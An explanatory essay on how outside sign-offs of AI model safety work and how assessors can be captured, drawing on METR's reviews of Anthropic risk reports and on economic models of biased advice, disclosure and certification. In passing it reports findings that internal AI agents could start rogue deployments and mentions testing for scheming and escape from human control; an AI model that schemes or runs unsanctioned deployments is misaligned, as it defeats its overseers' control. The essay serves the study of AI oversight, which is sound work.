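# Outside sign-off as evidence that an AI model is safe, and how it can be captured

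## What an outside sign-off is and what it claims

An outside sign-off is a public statement, by a person or body outside an AI developer, that one of the developer's models, safety claims or safety practices is acceptable within a stated scope. Such statements are needed largely because developers keep secret much of what bears on a model's safety, from training records to methods that an attacker could copy, so outside readers have to rely on someone who has seen it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, pledged in the autumn of 2026 to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was one of the signatories.

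METR, a nonprofit that studies AI agents, gave a sign-off of this kind in May 2026. Anthropic had concluded in a risk report, which is a developer's own argument about how dangerous its models are, that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. A headline could accurately have reported either METR's agreement or its criticism.

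The scope was also narrow. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* does not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model that already existed, or the Anthropic report's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

### Three questions behind one verdict

An outsider who signs off may be saying that the model is safe, that the developer's argument is sound, or that the developer followed its own policy.

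An outside assessor can at most judge that a specific model, as currently used, is unlikely to cause a specific kind of harm. That judgement becomes outdated as the model, the software around it and its users change. Whether the written argument for safety is sound is a separate question, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. In its May review, METR separately graded whether Anthropic had explained the evidence for each main claim clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself believed it. METR's belief rested substantially on evidence from outside the report.

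The question about policy arises because developers set themselves thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which they promise closer study or stronger safeguards. Its answer can differ from the answer about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. A company can also follow its policy fully while the risk is high, if the policy promises too little.

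Some outside work answers none of the three questions. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, sorts assessments by function. In "confirmation", outsiders check the developer's own tests and reasoning. In "robustness" work, they apply methods of their own choosing or attack the model's safeguards. In "supplementation", they provide expertise or extra labour, for example when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for the developer's internal use. The specialist may greatly improve the test without judging the model, so a developer that says it "worked with outside experts" may have received their help without their approval.

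### The forms of outside check

Six forms of check are in use or have been proposed. They differ in who picks the assessor, how much the assessor sees and who controls the result. The table shows the usual arrangement for each.

| Form | Who chooses the assessor | What the assessor sees | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise | The developer; after release, anyone can volunteer | The model with its safeguards, sometimes notes on known weaknesses | Depends on the contract; volunteers decide for themselves |
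| Capability test before release | The developer, by granting early access | A version close to the final model, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and some documentation | The assessor, often only with the developer's approval |
| Review of a risk report | The developer | The report, often unredacted, and whatever supporting material the developer supplies | The assessor, subject to redaction and in some cases a veto |
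| Embedded assessment | The developer | Training, decisions and staff, with access close to an employee's | The assessor, on terms that are still unsettled |
| Audit against a standard | Usually the company under audit, unless a law or regulator decides | Non-public records, systems and staff, as deep as the level of assurance requires | The auditor, often as a summary, with the full report going to the board or a regulator |
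| Endorsement by a critic | Nobody, though a developer can offer early access | Public material, as a rule | The critic |

The last column is the hardest to check from outside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that when developers give assessors non-public information, they typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessors' work.

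In a red-team exercise, outsiders try to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but testers who find none cannot rule one out, because they may have missed it in the time they had. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that results depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and that the most dangerous attacks may emerge only after release, when many more kinds of attacker try.

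A capability test measures what a model can do, such as carry out a long piece of software work unaided. Here too, the result is reassuring when the testers could not get the model to do the dangerous thing, but it provides almost no evidence about safeguards. Testers also usually need an invitation from the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on models, dated from March 2023 to September 2026. METR marks twelve as partnerships with a developer. The other three, which it marks as having no company involvement, all cover the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

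Readers have sometimes overestimated what such tests involved. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked not to be described as having "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, the subjects of its first report. It had worked under a nondisclosure agreement with no right to tell outsiders what it found, it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected its findings to inform the decision to deploy.

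Reviewers of a risk report look for gaps in its argument, such as an unstated assumption or a conclusion that goes beyond its data. But they are poorly placed to catch a fault that the developer never wrote down, and unless they test the model themselves, they depend on honest answers from the company. These reviews also vary in depth. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, along with other material, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

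METR's November review came out of a much larger exercise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and that it read internal data and interviewed roughly fifteen employees but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic held a redaction right, the contractual right to remove non-public information from what an assessor publishes. METR could disclose that cuts had been made and whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers got the full conclusions but could not check much of the support for them.

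Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside the company, observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. They are better placed than any tester of a finished model to answer the policy question, because they can check day to day whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators began working at Anthropic in October 2026 and that the company has no veto over their conclusions. The arrangement is very new, and Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

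An audit, in the strict sense, needs criteria to check against. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception. They place the best current practice in AI at the lowest level and judge the upper two not yet feasible.

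Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because developers do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly check and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Her disagreement with Brundage and his co-authors is narrower than it looks, since they also hold that auditing requires a meaningful set of standards, and she thinks the auditor's role is worth aiming for. For now, though, a company that announces an "audit" of a model's safety has usually commissioned one of the other checks. It is easier to deliver a real audit of narrower matters, such as whether a company followed a written procedure.

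Unlike all of these, endorsement by a critic doesn't require an engagement. A critic is a person or body with a public record of doubting the developer or the safety of its technology. The endorsement gets its force from that record and little of it from inspection, because a critic mostly sees only what is public. Critics' verdicts also tend to be mixed, which makes them easy to quote selectively. For example, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), credits the company with a relatively strong safety culture and in the same sentence calls that culture inadequate.

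### The main assessors

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. Apollo Research specialises in testing for scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, assesses whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests advanced models, often before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work within the American government. Brundage and colleagues report that both government bodies have found problems that developers then fixed before launch.

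The largest newcomer among commercial testers is the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Accounting firms matter so far mainly as an example for AI auditing to follow. Brundage and his co-authors want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, based on the US board that oversees public companies' auditors.

### Capture

Capture is a lasting bias in an assessor's judgement or reporting in favour of the party it assesses, whether or not it is intended. Unlike bribery, in which someone buys a particular verdict and both sides know it, capture requires no agreement, and a captured assessor may sincerely believe everything it publishes.

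Capture is harder to distinguish from incompetence. In AI testing, a clumsy tester with no ties to the developer can still make errors that favour it, by failing to bring out a dangerous ability that the model has. In many other fields, an incompetent inspector errs in both directions, so errors that all favour the client look suspicious. A better guide for AI testing is whether the error would be fixed by more skill and time, which suggests incompetence, or by different incentives or terms, which suggests capture. Both are current concerns, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

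Capture can work through money, access, staff, social ties and control over publication. Money is the most familiar channel. Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, and said when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Other financial ties matter too. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than a hundred people, would bar embedded evaluators from having other significant business with the developer and from taking any reward that depends on their findings.

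An assessor that takes no fee can still suffer from access dependence, which means it needs a developer's continued goodwill to work at all. In early 2026 the assessor METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might run without their owners' knowledge. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes a long, frank note on how the need for good working relationships shaped the study. METR gave each company the right to drop out without the public learning that it had taken part. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment.

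Staff moves and social ties can also bias an assessor, in less visible ways. People move between developers and assessors, and someone who hopes to make that move has a reason to stay on good terms with the other side. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants METR would probably have to recuse itself. The comparison fairly shows how far AI assessment is from financial audit, but it establishes only an opportunity for bias, and proving that a finding was biased would take separate evidence.

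A developer's control over publication can affect a review even if the developer never uses it. Anthropic held a general veto over METR's May review and made no redactions. But a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a draft before anyone asks, and an outsider could not detect this by comparing the final text with the contract. METR has still published unwelcome results. Its May review found significant faults in Anthropic's reasoning despite the veto. Its report on the four companies, which none of them had the right to approve, concluded that their internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments.

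## Theory: when an endorsement should change a listener's mind

How much a sign-off should raise a reader's confidence that a model is safe depends on how often the same assessor would also have signed off an unsafe one. If an assessor approved every model, its sign-off would not help readers tell the safe ones from the unsafe. METR's published criticisms count in its favour because they show that it sometimes withholds approval.

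### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a belief, is simplest in terms of odds. A reader who thinks a model 80% likely to be safe gives odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. After a sign-off, the rule is:

odds after = odds before × (probability of a sign-off if the model is safe ÷ probability of a sign-off if it is unsafe)

The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If the new odds are o, the probability is o/(1 + o). "Safe" here means whatever narrow claim the assessor signed.

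Suppose a strict assessor would sign off 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio of its sign-off is 0.95 ÷ 0.2, or 4.75. If a listener starts out 80% confident that a model is safe, the sign-off raises the odds from 4 to 19, and the listener's confidence to 95%. A lenient assessor that would sign off 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones has a likelihood ratio of about 1.19, so its sign-off raises the same listener's confidence only to about 83%. Both assessors may publish the same words about the same model, and a reader cannot learn from those words how likely the assessor would have been to sign off an unsafe one.

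The rate of false sign-offs also limits the likelihood ratio. An assessor can approve at most 100% of safe models, so the ratio can never exceed one divided by the share of unsafe models it approves. A reader who starts with a 0.8 probability that a model is safe needs a ratio of about 25 to reach 0.99. An assessor that approves more than about 4% of unsafe models cannot provide that ratio, even if it approves every safe model.

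These rates are hypothetical. Nobody can estimate real ones yet, because no AI assessor has judged enough models whose true safety later became clear. Readers have to guess the false sign-off rate from indirect signs, such as whether the assessor had enough access to find a fault and enough freedom to report it.

Several sign-offs are better than one only to the extent that the assessors would make different mistakes. Two strict assessors whose errors were independent would together raise a listener's belief that the model is safe from 0.8 to about 0.99, because their likelihood ratios multiply. If both worked from the same company documents, both would miss any fault missing from those documents, and the second sign-off would add little.

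### Biased advisers

The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in *The value of biased information* (1985) that a rational decision maker will sometimes do better with a biased adviser than with an unbiased one.

Suppose a listener starts with a probability of 0.8 that a model is safe. A hostile critic who would sign off 50% of safe models and only 2% of unsafe ones has a likelihood ratio of 25, so the critic's sign-off raises that probability to about 0.99. A friendly reviewer who would sign off 99% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones has a ratio of 1.65, so this reviewer's sign-off raises it only to about 0.87. But the friendly reviewer's refusal is forty times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one, and it lowers the probability to about 0.09. The critic's refusal lowers it only to 0.67, because the critic turns down half of all safe models.

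| Assessor | Signs off if safe | Signs off if unsafe | Likelihood ratio of a sign-off | Belief after a sign-off | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Lenient | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Hostile critic | 50% | 2% | 25 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Friendly reviewer | 99% | 60% | 1.65 | 0.87 | 0.09 |

Which adviser is more useful depends on what the listener would do without advice. Suppose a company will use a model for low-stakes work if the model is at least 50% likely to be safe. Starting from 80%, it would go ahead, and only a refusal from the friendly reviewer would stop it. A hospital that insists on 95% would start out unwilling, and only the critic's sign-off could change its decision. This illustrates Calvert's result that people can have good reason to consult advisers who share their own leaning. Only a verdict against that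 leaning could change what they do, and such a verdict is most convincing from someone reluctant to give it. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's warning cannot.

The result changes if the listener has a third option. Oliveros and Várdy (2012), in *Demand for Slant*, studied voters who choose a newspaper to guide their vote. In their example, a newspaper that leans towards candidate D supports D 75% of the time when D is the better choice, and supports the rival R 65% of the time when R is better. Its support for R is stronger evidence (a likelihood ratio of 2.6) than its support for D (2.1). A voter who leans slightly towards D and has to vote should therefore read this newspaper rather than one that leans equally towards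 R. But if voters can abstain, many who lean towards D do better with the newspaper that leans towards R. They would abstain after bad news about D, so they mainly need good news about D to be reliable. Buyers of AI systems are often in a similar position, since they can delay or restrict their use of a model instead of rejecting it. A buyer who leans towards adoption, and would wait if the assessor withheld its endorsement, may learn more from a strict assessor than from a friendly one.

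A biased adviser can still be honest. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) models newspapers that each receive noisy but truthful information about two candidates and endorse the Democrat if the evidence passes a certain bar. A Republican-leaning paper sets the bar higher, so its endorsement of a Democrat implies stronger evidence. Knight and Chiang tested this on survey answers from 32,014 people during the 2000 and 2004 American presidential campaigns, comparing readers' voting intentions before and after each paper's endorsement. They estimated that the *New York Times*, given its ownership and its readers' leanings, had a 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat in 2000, and that its endorsement won over less than 1% of its readers, compared with about 3% for the surprising endorsements by the *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times*. The evidence is suggestive but not firm,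 because only 12% of the sample answered after the endorsement, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers estimated a paper's leaning from the views of local residents instead of its readers.

A developer that needs to persuade a doubtful public thus has a reason to seek a sceptic's endorsement. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, extended Calvert's model to a policy maker who favours a project but needs the consent of a more reluctant parliament. Suppose the project's unknown benefit lies anywhere between −10 and 10, with every value equally likely. An enthusiast who recommends it whenever the benefit exceeds −6 will do so 80% of the time, but the recommendation implies an average benefit of only 2. A sceptic who requires more than 4 will recommend it 30% of the time, and the recommendation implies an average of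 7. If parliament needs to expect a benefit of at least 5, only the sceptic can convince it. The policy maker therefore chooses an adviser whose view is closer to parliament's than hers is, accepting a greater risk that the adviser won't recommend the project.

This reasoning requires listeners to know the adviser's bias, as Letterie and Swank assume they do. Even a small doubt about that bias makes a sign-off much weaker evidence. If there is a 10% chance that the hostile critic has quietly come to judge models as the friendly reviewer does, the likelihood ratio of the critic's sign-off drops from 25 to about 7, and the remaining probability that the model is unsafe rises from 1% to more than 3%. The drop is so large because an honest critic almost never approves an unsafe model, so most false sign-offs would come from a captured one.

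The bias also has to be stable, because a critic may have relaxed their standard since earning their record. And the verdict must not have been bought. Praise from a critic who would praise any model for a fee has a likelihood ratio of 1, whatever the critic's reputation, though that reputation may give the critic a reason to refuse the fee. Real critics rarely make these conditions easy to check.

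Chung and Harbaugh find that even experts known to be unbiased tend to recommend what the decision maker already favours, and that decision makers discount the advice accordingly. An assessor with no stake in a developer's success might still be reluctant to oppose a launch that everyone expects.

The discussion so far has taken the adviser's knowledge as fixed, but disagreement can also affect how hard an adviser looks for evidence. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) models advisers who want the same outcome as the decision maker but start with different beliefs. Those who disagree more have a stronger incentive to look for evidence, partly because they hope to persuade, but they also disclose less of what they find. The best adviser for the decision maker still disagrees to some degree. This supports using critics as testers as well as commentators, provided they must publish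 findings that go against their own view.

Better informed evaluators can also be more biased. Critics mostly see public material, while evaluators who work inside a company learn much more and may grow closer to it. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the aligned adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful, and give up on the informed one only if the bias grows further. Adding an adviser therefore doesn't always help the leader, even when the advice is free.

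### Why praise from an interested party carries little

A developer's own statement that its model is safe has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if the developer would say the same about an unsafe model. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, meaning a message that takes no money or effort to send and that the listener cannot verify. The standard analysis is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which models a sender who knows something a listener does not, and a listener whose action affects them both. In the model, when their interests differ, the sender can in effect communicate only which of several ranges the truth lies in, not where within that range.

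For example, suppose that a model's safety is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and that the listener wants to trust it to exactly that degree. The developer wants the listener to trust it by 0.1 more, and for each side, too much trust is as bad as too little. The listener can't take an exact figure at face value, because the developer would then add 0.1 to it. But the developer can credibly say whether the model's safety is below or above 0.3. The listener responds to "below" with trust of 0.15, the middle of that range, and to "above" with trust of 0.65. A developer whose model is at exactly 0.3 wants trust of 0.4, halfway between the two responses, so it has no preference between the messages. Developers with less safe models prefer the lower response and those with safer models prefer the higher one, so all of them tell the truth. If the developer wanted 0.25 or more in extra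 trust, the listener could learn nothing from any message.

The same reasoning applies to praise from investors, business partners and anyone else who benefits from the developer's success. They may be sincere and well informed, but a listener who cannot check their claims cannot tell when they are right from when they would have said the same thing regardless.

An assessor's statement can escape this problem if a false statement would damage the assessor's reputation or expose it to legal liability, or if the assessor shows the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on direct communication into models of cheap talk and models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A single outside review can contain both. In METR's November 2026 assessment of research at Anthropic, readers can examine the evidence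 that Anthropic did not redact but must take METR's word about the rest, where METR's incentives matter more than its methods.

Adding a second expert with a stake in the outcome may not help. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) shows that if two experts both know the truth perfectly and are biased in the same direction, a decision maker never gains from consulting both. Consulting both can be worthwhile if their biases are opposed. Real assessors make mistakes, so a second friendly reviewer might still catch an error the first missed. But if the worry is what reviewers are willing to say, a developer would provide more reassurance by adding a critic than another partner.

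### What silence implies

If assessors can publish verifiable results, one might expect developers with good results to publish them and everyone else to look bad. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this "unravelling" argument in 1981. In one model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product.

Suppose that every developer has a test score between 0 and 100, that all scores are equally common, and that each developer can publish either its true score or nothing. If the public assumed that silent developers scored 50 on average, every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. The silent ones would then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would want to publish too. This would repeat until only the developers with the very lowest scores had nothing to gain by publishing. The others would disclose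 their scores without a law requiring it, because the public would assume that silent developers had scored badly.

But the argument requires that publishing is free, that everyone interprets a score in the same way, and that the public knows each developer has a score. People also have to be suspicious enough, and in laboratory versions of the game they often are not. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye examined what happens when outsiders do not know whether a company's manager has received news about the firm. A manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

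In the example of the scores, suppose that only three-quarters of developers have been tested, that the public cannot tell which ones, and that untested developers cannot prove they are untested. Unravelling now stops at a score of about 33. Half of the silent developers are untested and would score 50 on average. The other half are hiding scores below 33, which average about 17. The public therefore values a silent developer at about 33, and no developer with a lower score has a reason to disclose it. If 96% of developers had been tested, the cut-off would fall to about 17.

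For AI, this means that an unpublished assessment does far less damage to a developer's reputation if the public does not know it took place. Suppose a developer publishes only sign-offs, and uses the strict assessor, who would sign off 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. If readers know that the assessment took place, silence should cut their belief that the model is safe from 0.8 to 0.2. If they think there was a 60% chance of an assessment, silence should cut it only to about 0.66.

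Disclosing that a test took place is therefore valuable even without its results. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* later studied a case in which investors may find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the worse the news that the firm will still choose to disclose. A public record of which models had been tested, and by whom, would put similar pressure on AI developers to disclose unfavorable results.

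METR's study of four AI companies in early 2026 let each company drop out unannounced. This may have made companies more willing to join, but it also means that nobody can infer anything from the absence of a fifth company. In contrast, METR disclosed that Anthropic had made cuts to METR's November assessment of the company, so readers at least know that they have not seen everything.

Outsiders cannot assume that the missing material is unfavourable. Dye deals with information whose release would change a firm's share price but not its future earnings. But if release would itself be costly, a firm has a reason to keep even good news private. A developer may cut a passage because it would help a competitor or an attacker, and an outsider usually cannot tell this from a cut made to hide a weakness. An assessor who has seen the passage can, so its comments on the reasons for redactions are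 worth reading closely.

Compulsory publication would stop the developer from hiding results, but the developer could still gain by choosing the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who must by law report the full results of an investigation to a judge. The judge starts out 30% sure the defendant is guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. After an incriminating result, the judge is exactly 50% sure and convicts. This leads to the conviction of 60% of defendants, though everyone knows only 30% are guilty.

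The hospital that insists on 95% certainty could meet the same difficulty. A developer free to design the test would choose one that every safe model passes, along with about 21% of unsafe ones. A pass would then raise the hospital's confidence that the model is safe from 80% to exactly 95%. A stricter test would make failure more likely and gain the developer nothing. The hospital reads the result correctly, but it learns only the minimum needed to get its agreement.

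### Why a certifier may reveal only a pass

An independent certifier can profit more from a less informative test, even though information is what it sells. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed this for a class of markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. In these markets, a certifier with no competitors maximises its profit by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

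The explanation lies in what buyers assume about sellers without a certificate. Suppose that quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If a certifier reveals exact quality for a fee of 25, only the better half of sellers buy a certificate. Uncertified goods then sell for 25, the average quality of the worse half, so a seller with quality below 50 would pay more for the certificate than it gained. The certifier earns an average of 12.5 per seller in the market, and no other fee would earn it more. Now suppose that it gives every paying seller the same certificate. If buyers assume that uncertified goods have a quality of 0, those goods sell for nothing and certified goods sell for the average of 50, so even the lowest-quality seller will pay up to 50 for a certificate. Because every seller is then certified, buyers learn nothing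 from the certificate, and the certifier earns four times as much as before.

In this extreme case every product is worth at least something, so the certifier has no reason to reject any. If some products are worse than useless, the certifier has a reason to set a minimal standard and reject those below it. Buyers then learn that a certified product has passed, but not by how much. If the customers of AI companies came to treat the lack of an outside sign-off as a serious warning, developers would want a sign-off even if it contained very little information, and an assessor paid by the developer would have little financial reason to disclose more.

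The result assumes a single certifier that wants to maximise profit and can discover the true quality. The certifier announces its fee and disclosure rule in advance and keeps to them, so it never sells a false certificate. The result also assumes that quality is fixed before the certifier arrives, which fits AI badly because developers decide how much to spend on safety. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* analyses sellers who choose their own quality, and finds that a certifier gives them a stronger incentive to improve it, although quality remains lower than if buyers were fully informed. In that setting, the certifier's best policy can range from full disclosure to partial and noisy disclosure. An assessor that takes no fees, such as METR, also lacks the assumed profit motive.

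Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can reverse the result and lead to full disclosure. A rival could offer to reveal exact quality, which would attract the best sellers away from the uninformative certificate. The average quality of the remaining sellers would fall, and the next best would then want to leave too, much as in the unravelling argument. Full disclosure is only a possible outcome, and it depends on certifiers reporting honestly. If sellers could shop for a favourable verdict, more certifiers might make matters worse.

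*Coarse Grades* argues that a certifier that reports only pass or fail may be trying to inform the public better rather than to increase its own profit. When certification is voluntary and costly, a middling firm may stay away if it expects a middling grade, but take part if it can share a grade with better firms. The public then learns something about more firms, though less about each. US government labels for household appliances are consistent with this. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets an efficiency standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives exact figures. On this view, a simple pass is easier to justify when AI developers can refuse assessment than when the law requires it.

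## Theory: how payment, selection and access tilt the assessor

How often an assessor signs off unsafe models depends on what it would lose by reporting a fault, who decides which assessors get work, and which of their reports the public sees.

### The condition for truthful reporting

In the standard economic model of this problem, a principal relies on a supervisor to find out something about an agent. In AI, the agent is the developer, the supervisor is the assessor, and the principal is the public or a government acting for it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses what happens when two of the parties can make a deal at the expense of the third. In Tirole's model, the supervisor sometimes obtains proof about the agent and sometimes learns nothing. It can't forge proof, but it can hide what it has and claim to have found nothing. The agent will pay up to what this silence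 is worth to it, so the principal has to make disclosure worth more to the supervisor than the agent's best offer. Tirole concluded that such coalitions can considerably reduce both supervisors' effort and communication within an organisation.

In AI the principal usually pays the supervisor nothing, so an assessor seldom gains directly from disclosing a fault. What restrains it, if it cares only about its own interests, is the fear that someone will find out. It will report a fault only if

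chance of exposure × loss on exposure > value of the client's goodwill

Exposure here means that outsiders later learn that the assessor hid or ignored the fault. If a relationship with a developer is worth 2 million dollars and the chance of exposure is 10%, the loss on exposure must exceed 20 million dollars to deter the assessor. Many assessors do not have that much to lose. One whose entire business is worth 8 million dollars would be deterred only by a chance of exposure above 25%.

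Only the goodwill that an honest report would destroy counts in this condition. If the developer would keep the assessor half the time even after an unfavorable report, honesty costs 1 million on average, and the loss from exposure only has to exceed 10 million. Delay raises the required loss. If exposure would come ten years later and the assessor discounts future losses by 10% a year, the loss has to exceed about 52 million instead of 20 million.

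The calculation should also include conscience. Most people would dislike hiding a danger, and they would feel that discomfort immediately, whether or not anyone found out. An assessor that would rather give up 2 million dollars than hide a fault needs no threat of exposure to make it report one. The choice of people is therefore at least as important as the penalties, provided that those people recognise when they are hiding a fault.

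Assessors often don't need to hide findings to favour a developer. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish deals to misreport what a supervisor has found from deals in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. An AI assessor could avoid looking without any explicit deal, by accepting a short testing period or a scope that leaves out the likeliest weakness. This is much less likely to be exposed, because there is no hidden finding to discover. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply, but thorough safety testing of a frontier model is neither cheap nor sure to settle the question.

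The condition also applies to assessors that take no fee. The developer's goodwill matters to them because it gives them access, which is worth whatever they could not do without it. For a nonprofit that studies unreleased models, that could include most of its research, its appeal to donors and recruits, and its influence on the developer's decisions. Few companies build frontier models, so losing access to one is serious. A sincere concern for safety can even add to the pressure to soften a finding, since an assessor may reason that doing so will preserve its chance to catch something worse next year. On the other hand, a developer that shuts out a respected assessor may attract suspicion. The more that suspicion would hurt the developer, the less credible its threat to withdraw access, and the less the assessor risks by reporting honestly.

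### Where reputation stops working

Credit-rating agencies grade the risk that borrowers will fail to repay, and the issuers of the debt usually pay them. The obvious objection is that this gives the agencies a reason to rate too generously. They have long replied that they would never risk their reputation for one client. In terms of the condition, they claim that the loss on exposure is very large.

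Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) tested this defence in a formal model in *Rating the raters*. They found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When much of its income comes from complex products, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates ratings. It can trade its reputation for income because investors believe its false ratings too. They therefore favour a "platform-pays" system, which would break the direct commercial link between issuer and agency.

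By the same arithmetic, an assessor with more income from other clients has more to lose by protecting a developer. An accounting firm that has a 10% chance of being exposed, and would then lose 30 million dollars of unrelated business, expects to lose 3 million by protecting a client worth 2 million. At the same odds, a specialist with a business worth 8 million expects to lose only 0.8 million. This is a reason to prefer large, diversified assessors, but only if their other business is with other clients. If the firm also sells consulting services to the developer, it has more to lose by upsetting the developer.

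Reputation also depends on people seeing failures. Suppose an assessor reviews a hundred models, twenty of them unsafe, and each unsafe model it approves has a 5% chance of failing in a way that outsiders notice. A strict assessor that approves four of the twenty has an 81% chance of a clean record, while a lenient one that approves sixteen has a 44% chance. Even after a hundred reviews, a clean record is less than twice as likely for the strict assessor, and few AI assessors have done anything like that many.

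Catastrophic risk is harder still because a disaster may come years after the review, from a model that others have modified and that several assessors may have examined. If a hidden fault has a 5% chance of causing harm, investigators have a 50% chance of tracing the harm to it, and there is a 40% chance that the public then blames the assessor, the chance of exposure is 1%. Protecting a $2 million relationship is then profitable unless exposure would cost the assessor more than $200 million. An assessor can lose no more than it has, however many people are harmed. Meanwhile, the developer will notice at once if the assessor wrongly delays a safe model.

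A faulty assessment can also be exposed before anyone is harmed. A second assessor can repeat the test, an employee can disclose a suppressed draft, or researchers can find the fault after release. Repeatable tests and protection for employees make such exposure more likely, so they are valuable even when the first assessor has done nothing wrong.

Reputation is also worth more to an assessor in some market conditions than in others. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro model this for rating agencies in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, and find that accuracy is more likely to fall when fees are high, defaults are unlikely and competition for analysts is intense. An AI boom has parallels to all three, since developers can pay a great deal, disasters have been rare so far, and developers want to hire the people who can test frontier models.

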